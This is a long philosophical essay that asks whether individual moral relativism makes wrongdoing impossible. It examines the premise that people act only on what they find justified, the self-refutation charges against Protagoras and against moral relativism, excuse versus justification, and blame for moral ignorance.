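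Even if Hare were right, it would help the critics little. On his account, Medea really does what she thinks she ought not to do, so the critics would still have to explain why her act isn't wrong by her own standard. And if a person's sincere principles are by definition the ones he acts on, then saying that he found his act justified only means that he did it. Individual relativism would then imply that whatever anyone freely does is right, but this would follow from Hare's definition, not from any psychological fact. A relativist can answer that a person's standard also includes the principles he regrets breaking.

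### Wanting the bad, and not caring

A weak-willed person is in conflict with himself, but other wrongdoers are not. Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that philosophers had wrongly assumed that people are attracted only to what they judge good. He wrote that what moves people depends on "large arrays of complex psychic structures, such as mood, energy, and interest". A depressed person can see the good in something and not be attracted to it, and an angry person can want to do harm because it is harm.

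Defenders of the guise of the good have a reply about the angry person, and they usually test it on Milton's Satan, who resolves, "Evil, be thou my good." Anscombe suggested that the good Satan sees in evil is the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Tenenbaum adds that Satan shows no taste for foul food or badly played music, so he cannot be attracted to badness in general. Raz (2016) argues in *The Guise of the Bad* that acting for the sake of the bad, so far as it is possible, does not contradict the thesis. Taliaferro and Knuths (2023), in *How Sinful Is Sin?*, defend a version on which people choose what appears to them good or least bad, which they think makes wrongdoing intelligible.

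These replies may well succeed, but they defend the thesis by making it compatible with every sort of wickedness. If it is true even of Satan, who knows he is doing evil, it can't show that nobody does what he believes to be wrong.

Kieran Setiya doubts even the claim that people always see some good in what they do. He argues that to act intentionally, I need to know the reason that explains my act, and a reason can explain an act without being a good one. So I could act on a reason that I know is bad. Tenenbaum answers that other people can explain my act by a reason they think is bad, but it doesn't follow that I can act on a reason I think is bad. Similarly, other people can say that I hold a false belief, but I can hardly believe something while thinking it false.

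Ronald Milo's work on wickedness bears more directly on the permissibility claim. In *Virtue, Knowledge, and Wickedness* (1998), he defines wickedness as a defect of character that often makes a person prefer to do what he acknowledges to be wrong. His ordinary case is someone who has some concern for others but cares more about getting something he wants, such as wealth, when morality gets in the way. Milo thinks this defect is quite common.

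Milo classified kinds of wrongdoing in his 1984 book *Immorality*, and Barry summarises the classification in *Wickedness Redux*. The table applies five of these kinds to an engineer who signs without inspecting.

| Kind of wrongdoing | The engineer's state of mind | Does he find signing justified? | Does his own standard forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perverse wickedness | He believes that signing is right | Yes | No |
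| Moral negligence | He thinks false reports are wrong but doesn't recognise this as one | He sees nothing wrong with it | Yes |
| Amorality | He has no moral principles about reports | He has no moral view of it | No |
| Preferential wickedness | He thinks it wrong but wants the fee more | No | Yes |
| Moral indifference | He thinks it wrong and doesn't care | No | Yes |

The motivation premise implies that everyone belongs in the first row. The engineer in the original example does belong there, because he was convinced that his signature would do no harm. This made him a convenient example for the critics, but he is not a typical wrongdoer.

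Some philosophers deny that anyone could belong in the last row. They hold that a moral belief brings some motivation with it, so a person who says "It's wrong, and so what?" doesn't fully grasp what he is saying. Milo answers that a cruel person can understand all the reasons a decent person would give against cruelty, and why they move decent people, without being moved himself. One objector suggested to him that the cruel person might only believe, and not know, that his act is cruel. That wouldn't affect the critics' argument, because a person who merely believes that his act is wrong still doesn't find it permissible.

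Even the worst people seldom seem to do evil for its own sake. Barry mentions Franz Stangl, the commandant of the Treblinka death camp, who said he had acted to survive, and Adolf Eichmann, in whom Hannah Arendt found no motive beyond his own advancement. Anyone can see good in survival and promotion. Barry also thinks that real people who could plausibly be called evil seem to know full well that what they do is evil.

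### What people report about their own conduct

Psychologists have asked people what they think of their own acts. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports experiments in which each participant assigned one task to themselves and another to someone else, who would supposedly believe that chance had decided. One task earned raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. In the first experiment, 16 of the 20 participants took the better task, and only one participant said that doing so was the most moral way to decide. In later experiments, the researchers supplied a coin and told participants that most people thought tossing it was fair. About half the participants tossed it, and around nine in ten of those ended up with the better task, far more than the half expected from a fair coin.

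These people did something they rated as less moral than the alternative. But a person can think an act less than ideal and still permissible, and in the first experiment, participants who took the better task rated the morality of their choice near the middle of the scale on average. The samples were also small. The coin-tossers are better evidence against the permissibility claim, because some of them must have ignored or reinterpreted a toss they had chosen to make.

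For *Morality in Everyday Life*, Hofmann and colleagues (2014) signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days and asked whether, in the past hour, they had done, experienced, witnessed or heard about anything moral or immoral. About 29 per cent of the 13,240 responses described something of the kind. Some participants called their own recent acts immoral, though as a group they reported doing more good deeds than bad ones. The replies can't show whether these participants already thought the acts immoral while they were doing them.

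*Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices with Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) reports answers from more than 2,000 academic psychologists in the United States about ten such practices. Those who admitted to a practice then rated whether it had been defensible, from 0 (no) to 2 (yes). Roughly two thirds admitted to having left some of a study's outcome measures out of a paper, and they rated this 1.84 on average. Fewer than 2 per cent admitted to falsifying data, and they rated it 0.16 on average.

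Most of these averages support the everyday idea behind the motivation premise, that people can usually defend what they do. Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz criticised the survey in 2016 because several of its questions were ambiguous and could cover harmless conduct, which would help to explain the high ratings. The falsifiers' answers are evidence against the everyday idea. There were a few dozen falsifiers at most, but nearly all of them said that what they had done was indefensible. They are unlikely to be a tiny exception in research as a whole. In a Dutch survey of about 6,800 academics, published in 2022, Gopalakrishna and colleagues estimated that about 4 per cent had falsified data in the previous three years, though they did not ask whether those academics thought it defensible.

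### Justifying it afterwards

Rationalisation makes the motivation premise look truer than it is. To rationalise an act is to find a justification for it that was not one's reason for doing it. The premise describes a person who does something because he judges it justified. A person who rationalises acts because he wants to, then looks for a justification because it is unpleasant to think badly of oneself. Both will give a justification if asked about the act later.

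Batson's coin experiment shows how little people need to justify their conduct to themselves. Participants who tossed the coin and still took the better task rated their conduct as more moral than those who took it without tossing. The other person got the worse task either way, but those who had tossed the coin could tell themselves that they had used a fair method.

People can also rationalise before they act, like the engineer who persuades himself that a glance at the drawings counts as checking them. He needs that excuse only because signing them seems to break his own principle.

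Memory can also err in the opposite direction. Someone who feels guilty afterward may wrongly remember knowing at the time that he was doing wrong. What people say while they are acting is therefore better evidence than what they say later. Sam, who condemns his drinking while he is drinking, is a stronger counterexample to the premise than any survey answer.

### How much of the premise survives

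There are serious arguments for the some-good claim, and it may be true of nearly everything people do intentionally. The best-option claim is false of weak-willed people unless "best" means something as thin as Davidson's outright judgment. The argument requires the permissibility claim, and that claim is false.

Individual agent relativism therefore leaves room for wrongdoing. Under it, the engineer who signs to get the fee while believing he shouldn't and the researcher who falsifies data while thinking it indefensible both do wrong. A code that required members only to follow their own consciences would forbid both acts. It would be somewhat useful to the well-meaning but easily tempted people for whom Lichtenberg thinks codes exist.

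Critics can still object that relativism excuses McFarland's zealot and the engineer who signs with a clear conscience. This objection is narrower than the claim that, under relativism, nobody ever does wrong.

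## Can an act be wrong when the person doing it believes it justified?

Even if the motivation premise were true and everyone acted with a conscience as clear as the engineer's, people could still do wrong unless believing an act justified made it so. Hardly anyone thinks that other kinds of belief become true just by being held. A nurse can be certain that a patient has no allergy to penicillin and give him a dose that nearly kills him. To avoid the conclusion that nobody does wrong, a relativist needs some way for a sincere moral belief to be false.

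### Moore on "right" and "I approve"

Under the simplest form of individual relativism, an act cannot be wrong if the person doing it believes it justified. G. E. Moore examined this theory in the third chapter of his *Ethics* (1912). It holds that a man who calls an act right is only stating that he has a certain feeling towards it, such as moral approval. If he does have the feeling, his statement is true and the act really is right. He could be mistaken only about his own feelings.

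The same goes for everyone else, so whatever anyone approves of is right and whatever anyone disapproves of is wrong. People often disagree about an act, and one person may approve of it today and disapprove next year. Moore concluded that, on this theory, the same act is quite often both right and wrong. He meant a particular act, such as Brutus's killing of Caesar, since killing in general may be right on one occasion and wrong on another. He thought it evident that no particular act could be both, but admitted that he couldn't prove this to someone who found the opposite evident.

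The objection Moore called fatal was that, on this theory, no two people ever disagree about right and wrong. If one man says "I like sugar" and another answers "I don't like sugar", they don't contradict each other. But Moore thought it a plain fact that people who dispute whether an act was right sometimes do. Lyons later raised the same difficulty about Alice and Barbara.

Infallibility is strangest for someone who is still undecided, because people who hesitate over a decision are usually afraid of getting it wrong. Suppose the engineer hesitates before signing and asks himself whether signing would be right. If "right" meant "I approve", he would not need to think about the structure or the people who use it. He would only need to find out how he felt, and his answer would be correct as long as he reported the feeling accurately.

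Moore also considered the theory that "this is right" means "I think this is right", which resembles the formula Brandt described. He argued that on this theory, the belief that an act is right would have no content. If the engineer believes that signing is right, he believes only that he believes that signing is right. The inner belief must have the same analysis, so he believes that he believes that he believes it, and so on without end, without ever believing anything about signing itself.

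Moore accepted that anyone who calls an act wrong shows that he thinks it wrong, just as anyone who says it is raining shows that he thinks it is raining. The retort "that's only what you think" is therefore true of any opinion, and it doesn't show that the opinion is about the speaker's own mind. Moore also allowed that nobody may ever know which acts are right. But people know what they themselves think, so anyone who says that right and wrong are unknowable has to deny that they consist in what each person thinks.

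Moore also conceded that his objections apply only to theories of what "right" means. Someone could still hold that whatever a person approves of is in fact right. Moore saw no reason to believe this without the theory of meaning, but some philosophers have since argued for similar views on other grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jesse Prinz argues from empirical studies linking moral judgment to emotion that an act is wrong if and only if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval towards it. He avoids Moore's contradiction by making the truth of "it was wrong" relative to the speaker's sentiments. By a sentiment he means a lasting disposition to feel certain emotions, so someone in a passing temper can make a judgment that is mistaken by the standard of their own sentiments.

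### Mistaken by one's own standard

Relativists can allow for much more error by distinguishing a person's conclusion about a case from what that person's fundamental principles imply about it, given the facts. The philosopher Sharon Street has developed a detailed version of this approach, which she calls constructivism. Her theory is about reasons for action in general, not the word "wrong", but it is easy to adapt. Greif (2025) argues in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* that her theory is a kind of individual relativism.

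Street holds that a judgment about what someone has reason to do is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons, together with the non-moral facts. A person's belief that she has a reason does not by itself give her one. In Street's words, "any mistakes she makes will, in the end, be on her own terms." Street imagines a simple creature that values only its own survival and comes across a plant it does not know is poisonous. The creature has a reason not to eat the plant, whether or not it ever finds out. A creature that valued only its own death would have a reason to eat it.

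Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, describes how ordinary people make such mistakes. In one version of his example, Laura orders bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered, and when she learns this, she agrees that she had reason not to order it. In another, she knows that it is endangered and thinks nobody should eat endangered species, but doesn't make the connection when she orders. In a third, she has never asked herself whether eating tuna might be wrong, because her parents often ordered it, although she thinks people should examine such habits. Other people may see the mistake before Laura does, so a relativist of this sort can tell someone that they are wrong and mean more than "I disapprove".

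The engineer who signed without inspecting believes that his signature will do no harm. Suppose he also holds that nobody may expose other people to serious danger without their knowledge. If a weld he would have examined has cracked, and people walk under it every day, then signing was wrong by his own principle, although he sincerely thought the principle permitted it. His mistake was about the facts, whereas the man who counted a glance at the drawings as checking them misapplied his principle.

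So this engineer violated his own standard, even though the motivation premise is true of him. To rule this out, a critic has to assume that people never misjudge their own standards, which is the infallibility Moore objected to.

The case is less clear if every weld turns out to be sound. If the engineer's principle forbids risking harm, he broke it by signing, since he had no way of knowing that the welds would hold. If it forbids only causing actual harm, he did not break it. He may never have decided which he believes, in which case there may be no answer to whether he did wrong by his own standard.

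Group relativists can make the same distinction. Doctors bled patients with pneumonia for centuries with the full approval of their profession. The profession also held that treatment should help the sick, and bleeding generally did not. The whole profession was therefore mistaken about bleeding by its own fundamental standard.

### Can a person break a principle without changing it?

Greif doubts that the repair allows for as much error as Street hopes. He accepts that people can go wrong through ignorance of the facts, but he doubts that the theory can account for people who know the facts and misjudge their own values. Alex values his future health and also enjoys smoking. On Street's account, he may be underestimating how much his health matters to him. But suppose Alex, knowing all this, says "To hell with it!" and decides to smoke indefinitely. He may be acting against his values, or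 he may have changed them, in which case he has made no mistake. Greif finds nothing in the theory that distinguishes the two.

There is often evidence, though, of whether a person has given up a principle or is only breaking it. If the engineer had given up the principle of never vouching for what he hasn't checked, he would not mind other engineers approving the lift in his own building without inspecting it. If he does mind, that suggests he still holds the principle, and so does his need for an excuse. Greif is right that some cases will remain undecidable, but people also find it hard to tell whether a friend has fallen out of love or is only angry, and they don't conclude that the two are the same.

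Another of his objections is harder to answer. A person who reasons badly may abandon a principle that he had good reason, by his own standard, to keep. His standard then changes, and so does what he ought to do. An engineer could use bad arguments to talk himself out of his scruples about inspection. His conclusion would be false when he first reached it, but true once he had thoroughly absorbed it. On this view a person can still be wrong, but he can become right by persisting in his error.

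Greif finds a related difficulty with remorse. He imagines that Alex was once a committed member of the Ku Klux Klan and now regrets it. If Alex's earlier standard supported his membership, and he had no false beliefs about the people he hated, then he had no conclusive reason to leave at the time, and his remorse is a mistake. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges past acts by the agent's standard at the time. An appraiser relativist avoids it because Alex judges his past by his current standard.

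### The coherent Caligula

The hardest case for the repair is someone with no errors to correct. Hopster takes an example from Allan Gibbard, who in 1999 imagined a Caligula who thinks he has reason to torture people for fun. He knows all the relevant facts, including how much his victims suffer, and his judgments are perfectly consistent. When he checks his desire to torture against everything else he values, he still endorses it. Street's theory implies that he judges correctly.

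Street accepts this, and she has used characters like Caligula against moral realists. *Moral Lottery* (2011), a post on a philosopher's blog, quotes a passage in which she lists him with other coherent eccentrics, such as a man devoted to counting blades of grass. A realist has to say that we can see the moral truth and these people cannot. Street compares this to insisting, without independent evidence, that one has won the New York Lottery. The post replies that she has no good grounds for the odds she assigns.

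Hopster defends Street's position in several ways. Other people still have reason to stop Caligula, because his conduct is wrong by their standards. A fully coherent being with Caligula's values may be too strange to count as a moral agent, and our intuitions about a being so unlike anyone we know may count for little. He adds that the historical Caligula was probably not coherent.

Hopster also points to experiments in which many people judged that neither side was mistaken in some moral disputes. In a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues, participants treated the question of first-trimester abortion as an objective matter in only 15 per cent of cases, though most of them classed it as a moral question. But they treated the question of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective in 60 to 85 per cent of cases, and torture for fun is surely more like the robbery, so the study counts against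 him. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested people's reactions to a coherent Caligula.

So the repaired form of individual relativism has a limited drawback. It clears people of wrongdoing when their conduct fits their deepest principles, they have no relevant false beliefs, and they have thought the matter through. McFarland's zealot makes war on unbelievers because he thinks God has told him to. If God has given no such command, the zealot is wrong by his own standard. Real wrongdoers tend to have false beliefs about their victims, or to make exceptions for themselves that they wouldn't allow others.

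Harman's professional criminals are more like Caligula, because they aren't acting out of ignorance or confusion. Relativists who insist that such people do wrong can judge them by the standard of the group or of whoever is judging. Expressivists face a similar question about whether a person's deepest attitudes could be mistaken.

### Conscience and guilt before relativism

"He thought he was doing the right thing" is a defence against blame, which is a separate matter from whether the act was wrong. Even people who aren't relativists are somewhat inclined to conclude that a sincere person did nothing wrong. Medieval philosophers were already arguing about how blame and wrongness are related.

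Peter Abelard went furthest in making guilt depend on conscience. In his *Ethics*, written in the late 1130s, he held that sin lies in consenting to what one believes one should not do, because this shows contempt for God. He concluded that people who persecuted Christ and his followers because they believed it their duty sinned in what they did, but would have been guiltier if they had gone against their conscience and spared their victims. Around 1140, a church council at Sens condemned the proposition that those who crucified Christ in ignorance had not sinned.

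Abelard nevertheless did not think that their belief made the crucifixion right. He wrote that an intention is not good just because it seems good to the person who has it. It must also be as good as the person thinks, or else unbelievers would do good works whenever they believed they were pleasing God. Abelard thus combined a subjective theory of guilt, which a relativist could accept, with a fixed moral truth that sincere people could miss.

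Thomas Aquinas addressed the problem in the thirteenth century in two articles of his *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 19, articles 5 and 6). In the first, he argues that a will is bad when it goes against a mistaken conscience, because someone who chooses a good thing while believing it evil chooses it as an evil. His example is a person who comes to believe in Christ while thinking it wrong to do so. On this view, Huckleberry Finn had a bad will when he helped Jim, although helping Jim was right.

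The next article asks whether a will is good when it follows a mistaken conscience. Aquinas notes that the people who killed the apostles thought they were serving God, yet their will was evil. Whether a mistake excuses the will depends on where the mistake came from. A man who thinks he ought to sleep with another man's wife has no excuse, because he had a duty to know the law against it. A man who sleeps with another woman, having mistaken her for his wife, does have an excuse, but Aquinas says only that this keeps his will from being evil, not that it makes his will good.

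According to Aquinas, a person with a mistaken conscience does wrong whether he follows it or defies it, but he can correct the mistake, since he is responsible for it. Engineers can likewise correct their mistakes about their profession's rules, which they have a duty to know. An engineer who believes that the rule on truthful reports doesn't apply to structures he feels sure of is like the man who misunderstood the law. An engineer who signs because a trusted assistant has given him a forged inspection record is more like the man who mistook a stranger for his wife.

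### Excuse and justification

In his 1956 paper *A Plea for Excuses*, J. L. Austin distinguished justifying an act from excusing it. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but does not accept full responsibility. Pleading an excuse therefore makes sense only if there was something wrong with the act.

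The conclusion that wrongdoing is impossible gets much of its plausibility from confusing excuse with justification. The argument is that the engineer acted on a sincere belief, so it would be unfair to blame him, and therefore he did nothing wrong. The last step treats an excuse as a justification. This is easy to miss because people say "he did nothing wrong" both of someone who acted rightly and of someone who was not at fault.

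An act can be wrong even if the person who did it is not to blame. Suppose an engineer relies on a forged record when he signs a report on a structure, and nobody blames him for signing. He still has to withdraw the report and warn the people who use the structure, and we would expect him to be troubled. If signing had been right, he would have no moral mistake to correct.

Wrongness can be tied to blame without ruling out blameless wrongs. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that we don't call an act wrong unless we mean that the person deserves some punishment for it, whether by law, by other people's opinion or by his own conscience. This seems to make a blameless wrong a contradiction. But Mill's account needs a qualification for excuses, since otherwise a nurse who poisoned her patient from a mislabelled bottle would have done nothing wrong. With the qualification, a wrong act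 is one that would deserve blame if the person had no excuse, so someone with a good excuse can be blameless and still have acted wrongly.

Philosophers also use "wrong" in more than one sense when someone is mistaken about the facts. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit distinguished what would be wrong given all the facts, what would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about the facts were true, and what would be wrong if the facts were as the evidence suggests. The nurse with the mislabelled bottle acts wrongly only in the first sense. None of these senses supports the critics' argument, because the only beliefs they take into account are about the facts, such as what is in the bottle. A nurse who knows that the bottle contains poison and thinks poisoning people is fine acts wrongly in all three senses.

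### Is moral ignorance an excuse?

Many philosophers accept that someone who blamelessly misjudges the facts has an excuse, but they disagree about someone who knows the facts and misjudges whether the act is wrong. Michael Zimmerman (1997) and Gideon Rosen (2003, 2004) argued that moral ignorance excuses in the same way, and that it excuses far more people than we think.

Rosen's best-known example is a slave owner in the ancient Hittite kingdom. Everyone around him takes slavery for granted, and it has never occurred to him that owning people might be wrong. Rosen has no doubt that slavery was wrong, but he claims that we cannot fairly blame the Hittite for failing to see what almost nobody of his time and place could have seen.

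The general argument is that someone who does wrong without knowing it is to blame only if he is to blame for not knowing. He is to blame for not knowing only if his ignorance came from something earlier that he is to blame for doing or failing to do, such as ignoring a warning. But he may not have known that this earlier conduct was wrong either, and then the same question arises about that ignorance. The chain can end in blame only if at some point he knowingly did wrong, so all blame depends on someone having acted against his own moral judgment.

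This argument has a surprising consequence when combined with the motivation premise:

1. A person is to blame for an act only if that act, or some earlier one that led to it, was one that he knew to be wrong when he did it.
2. People act only on what they find justified.
3. Therefore nobody is ever to blame for anything.

This argument doesn't depend on relativism, because its conclusion would follow even if there were a single moral truth that everyone could in principle discover. Critics who feel that a world of sincere people would be a world without guilt may be responding to this argument and mistakenly attributing its conclusion to relativism. The conclusion is also only about blame, so slavery would still be wrong in such a world, and a code could still forbid it.

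The sweeping conclusion fails because the motivation premise is false. Rosen nevertheless drew a sceptical lesson from line 1. Even when someone seems to have acted against his better judgment, it is hard to be sure that he still held that judgment when he acted and had not talked himself out of it a moment before. Rosen concluded that if blame requires clear-sighted wrongdoing, we can seldom be confident that anyone deserves it.

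William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from vices such as arrogance, laziness or dismissiveness, if we could reasonably have expected them to do better. He thinks this is true even if they never knew they were doing wrong. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who believes his business methods are proper.

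Elizabeth Harman, who is not the Harman who defends relativism, rejected moral ignorance as an excuse altogether in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011). She holds that people are to blame for wrong acts that come from caring too little about what matters morally, and that someone can care too little while being sure he is right. She thinks he can also be to blame for the false moral belief itself, even if no earlier misconduct led to it. In a later paper she describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people when the family's finances require it. He is sincere and may agonise over his duty, but few people would think that makes him innocent.

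Her view fits the engineer better than Rosen's does. He knew all the relevant facts, including that no inspection had taken place and that other people would rely on his report. He just didn't think it mattered much, and his colleague blames him for that. Rosen's view is more persuasive about the Hittite, who had no colleague to object and no written code to consult. An engineer whose code spells out his duties can hardly claim that only a moral genius would have seen them. Both sides assume that the act was wrong, because otherwise there would be nothing for ignorance to excuse.

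### State of mind in professional discipline

In judging such cases, some professional bodies separate the question of whether a member broke a rule from the question of the member's state of mind. Under the American Bar Association's *Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions*, adopted in 1986 and amended in 1992, a court that has found a violation chooses the sanction by considering the duty violated, the lawyer's mental state, the actual or potential injury, and any aggravating or mitigating circumstances.

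The standards define three mental states. A lawyer acts with intent if he consciously aims to bring about a particular result. He acts with knowledge if he is aware of the nature or circumstances of his conduct but has no such aim. He is negligent if he fails to heed a substantial risk that a reasonable lawyer would have heeded.

A lawyer who negligently mishandles a client's property has still broken the rules, though his state of mind affects the sanction. Disbarment is generally appropriate for a lawyer who knowingly converts a client's property to his own use and causes injury or potential injury. Suspension is generally appropriate for one who knows, or should know, that he is dealing with the property improperly. A negligent lawyer generally receives a reprimand, or a private admonition if there was little or no actual or potential injury.

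A person with a clear conscience can still act knowingly in this sense. In *In re Noonan* (1986), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a lawyer who takes a client's money does so knowingly if he knows that it is the client's and that the client has not authorised him to take it. It makes no difference whether he means to pay it back or uses it for a good purpose. Many such lawyers have presumably told themselves that they were only borrowing.

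Some rules do make the lawyer's state of mind part of the violation. The association's model rules forbid a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement to a court, so a lawyer who repeats a client's lie in good faith hasn't broken that rule. But the lawyer need only know that the statement is false, so a lawyer who lies to the court believing the lie justified has still broken the rule.

Discipline can also be appropriate when there is little fault to punish. Under the association's standards, disciplinary proceedings exist to protect the public and the administration of justice, which can require action against a careless lawyer who meant well. Abelard described the same practice in the church courts of his day. A poor mother takes her baby under her own covers to keep him warm, falls asleep and smothers him. The bishop gives her a heavy penance, although she acted from love, so that she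 and other women will be more careful.

Sincere conviction can count both for and against a lawyer. Under the association's standards, remorse and the absence of a dishonest or selfish motive are mitigating factors, while refusal to acknowledge the wrongful nature of the conduct is an aggravating one. A lawyer who broke a rule out of principle and tells the court that he would do it again could therefore get credit for his motive but still face a heavier sanction for refusing to admit that he did wrong.

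## Does relativism refute itself?

Critics who argue that relativism makes wrongdoing impossible often call it self-defeating. People use that word for at least four faults, and a view can have any one of them without the others.

Some views imply their own falsity. If it were true that there are no truths, there would be at least one truth, so the claim is false whatever the world is like.

Other claims could be true, but stating them undercuts them. For example, a man might never speak, but saying "I never speak" would make the claim false.

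Derek Parfit described a practical kind of self-defeat in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which people who follow a theory achieve the aims it gives them less well than they otherwise would. Lichtenberg's advertising professionals could be in this position, each paying for advertisements that cancel out the others'. Parfit did not think this always refutes a theory, since the theory may still be right about what people should aim at.

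Finally, a view can be consistent and easy to state and still imply something people cannot accept. For example, the theory that only creatures with language feel pain is consistent, but we reject it because it implies that babies feel no pain, and we are surer that they do than of any theory of pain.

### The premise that people sometimes do wrong

The argument that relativism makes wrongdoing impossible accuses it of having an unacceptable consequence. "No act that anyone does is wrong" is a consistent sentence, and a person can say it without undercutting it. To get from there to the falsity of relativism, the critics need another premise:

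4. Some of the things that people do are wrong.

A relativist can accept this and blame the motivation premise, which is false anyway, for the conclusion that nobody does wrong.

A relativist might instead reject premise 4 as begging the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar exchange, in which critics say that the Holocaust was obviously and objectively wrong, and relativists answer that this assumes what they deny. The encyclopedia adds that the critics may do better to argue that we have more reason to believe the Holocaust was objectively wrong than to believe any argument for relativism. The relativists' complaint is weaker against premise 4, which doesn't mention objectivity. Most relativists accept premise 4 too, because they think that people sometimes do wrong by the relevant standard.

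Someone who denies that wrongdoing is possible cannot say that anyone has ever wronged him, so he has nothing to forgive. He can regret his own conduct as a mistake, like a bad investment, but not as a wrong. He also cannot defend the engineer who signed without inspecting by saying that it would be wrong to punish him, because on this view punishing him wouldn't be wrong either.

He also loses the moral part of deciding what to do. The conclusion covers only acts that people actually do, so an act he refrains from might have been wrong. But if he knows in advance that whatever he does will not be wrong, he doesn't need to ask which of his options is right. He can still dislike cruelty and support laws against it, so the "complete chaos" that McFarland predicted need not follow.

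### Protagoras and the missing words

Plato made the most famous attempt to show that a kind of relativism implies its own falsity. In the *Theaetetus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 7*, 1921), Socrates examines the sophist Protagoras's doctrine that man is the measure of all things. He takes this to mean that things are, for each person, the way they appear to that person. If a wind feels cold to one man and not to another, it is cold for the first and not for the second, and neither is mistaken.

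Socrates starts from what other people think. In war, in illness and at sea, they regard those who know what to do almost as gods. They take wisdom to be true thinking and ignorance to be false opinion, so they believe that some people have false beliefs. If they are right, some beliefs are false, and if they are wrong, that belief is itself false. Either way, not every belief is true.

Socrates then turns to Protagoras' doctrine itself. If nobody believed it, not even Protagoras, it would be true for nobody. If Protagoras believes it and most people do not, it is more false than true, in proportion to the numbers on each side. Scholars usually consider this argument weak. Socrates' main argument is that Protagoras grants that everyone's opinions are true, including his opponents' opinion that his doctrine is false. He must therefore grant that his own opinion is false, while his opponents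 do not concede that theirs is. Everyone therefore disputes the doctrine, including Protagoras, and it is true for nobody.

The mathematician Theodorus protests that they are being too hard on his friend Protagoras. Socrates admits that if Protagoras could put his head out of the ground, he would probably prove them fools before sinking back down and running off.

Protagoras might well object that Socrates has left something out. His doctrine was that every belief is true *for the person who holds it*, and Socrates drops those words halfway through. Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, sets out the argument both ways:

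| Without "for" | With "for" |
|---|---|
| Every belief is true. | Every belief is true for the person who holds it. |
| Some people believe that this doctrine is false. | Some people believe that this doctrine is false. |
| So it is true that the doctrine is false. | So the doctrine is false for those people. |
| So the doctrine is false. | The doctrine may still be true for Protagoras. |

The argument on the left is valid, but it refutes a doctrine that Protagoras did not hold. The argument on the right does not damage his position. Gregory Vlastos thought that Plato dropped the words by accident. In a 1976 article, Myles Burnyeat found this hard to believe. Plato states the doctrine carefully just before he attacks it, and he has Socrates question Theodorus instead of the young Theaetetus so that Protagoras will get a serious hearing.

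Burnyeat argued that the qualified doctrine fails too. "True for him" has to mean more than "he believes it", or the doctrine would mean only that people believe what they believe. It has to mean that things really are that way in his world. But Protagoras's opponents believe the doctrine is false, so in their world it is false, and believing something there does not make it so. This contradicts Protagoras's claim that believing something makes it so for everyone. If he says instead that the doctrine holds only in his own world, he tells his opponents nothing about theirs. Burnyeat concluded that anyone who asserts something is committed to its being true without qualification, however many qualifiers he adds.

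If Burnyeat is right, Protagoras' real problem is that he cannot put his doctrine to other people without undercutting it. Erginel reaches a similar result by asking whether the doctrine applies to itself. Scholars disagree about whether it does, and Erginel thinks Plato left the question open on purpose because either answer creates a problem for Protagoras. If the doctrine is an exception to its own rule, at least one truth does not depend on anyone's belief, and the doctrine can no longer do what Plato introduced it to do, which is support the claim that all knowledge is perception. If it is not an exception, it is true only for those who already believe it. Erginel concludes that relativism about all truth either refutes itself or violates the conditions of rational discussion in some other way.

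### Relativism about morality alone

Shortly after the refutation, Socrates mentions people who accept only part of the doctrine. They hold that what is just or unjust is whatever each state thinks it is, for as long as the state thinks so, but they admit that a state can be mistaken about whether a law will benefit it. Socrates later compares a man who expects to get a fever with a doctor who expects that he won't. The man will not be feverish for himself and healthy for the doctor, so one of them will be wrong.

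This milder theory is close to modern group relativism, and the argument against Protagoras does not apply to it because it treats only right and wrong as relative. On this view, whether a weld has cracked does not depend on anyone's standard. The truth of the theory itself does not either, because the claim that right and wrong depend on a standard does not judge any act right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry, *Relativism*, calls such local relativism immune from the charge of self-refutation for this reason.

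Many relativists argue that there can be no absolute moral truth because reasonable people cannot settle their deepest moral disagreements. This argument faces what philosophers call the parity objection. Philosophers have not settled their disagreement about relativism either, so if persistent disagreement shows that there is no absolute truth about abortion, it seems to show that there is none about relativism.

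The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral relativism gives two standard replies. A relativist can accept that relativism is itself true in some metaethical frameworks and not in others. This is consistent, but it gives people who start from a different framework no reason to change their minds. Or the relativist can argue that reason can settle the dispute about relativism even though it cannot settle moral disputes. Evidence about language, psychology and the history of moral codes might help settle the dispute about relativism. It has not done so yet, but philosophers have had good evidence of this kind only recently compared with how long they have debated relativism.

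The objection damages an argument for relativism without showing that relativism is false. It does not affect Harman's case, for instance, so far as that case rests on the link between moral demands and people's motives. But it suggests that the argument from disagreement relies on an unreliable principle, that stubborn disagreement rules out absolute truth. People disagree stubbornly about the principle itself, so anyone who applies it consistently has to doubt it.

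### Is relativism itself a moral theory?

Relativists can exempt their theory from its own rule only if the theory is not itself a moral claim. Ronald Dworkin argued in his 1996 article "Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It" that it is one, because philosophers who claim to judge morality from outside it are taking part in it. On his view, someone who says that nothing is objectively wrong, and therefore that abortion isn't, has taken a position on abortion.

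Sepielli, who credits Dworkin with the idea, considers several ways in which relativism might seem to stand outside ethics. One is that it explains why certain things make acts wrong. Sepielli replies that ordinary moral theories can do this too. Someone might hold that acts are right when they follow certain rules, and that those rules matter because following them maximises well-being. Relativism might also seem to stand outside ethics because relativists often add a claim about what "right" means. A utilitarian could do the same, and utilitarianism would still be a theory about how to act.

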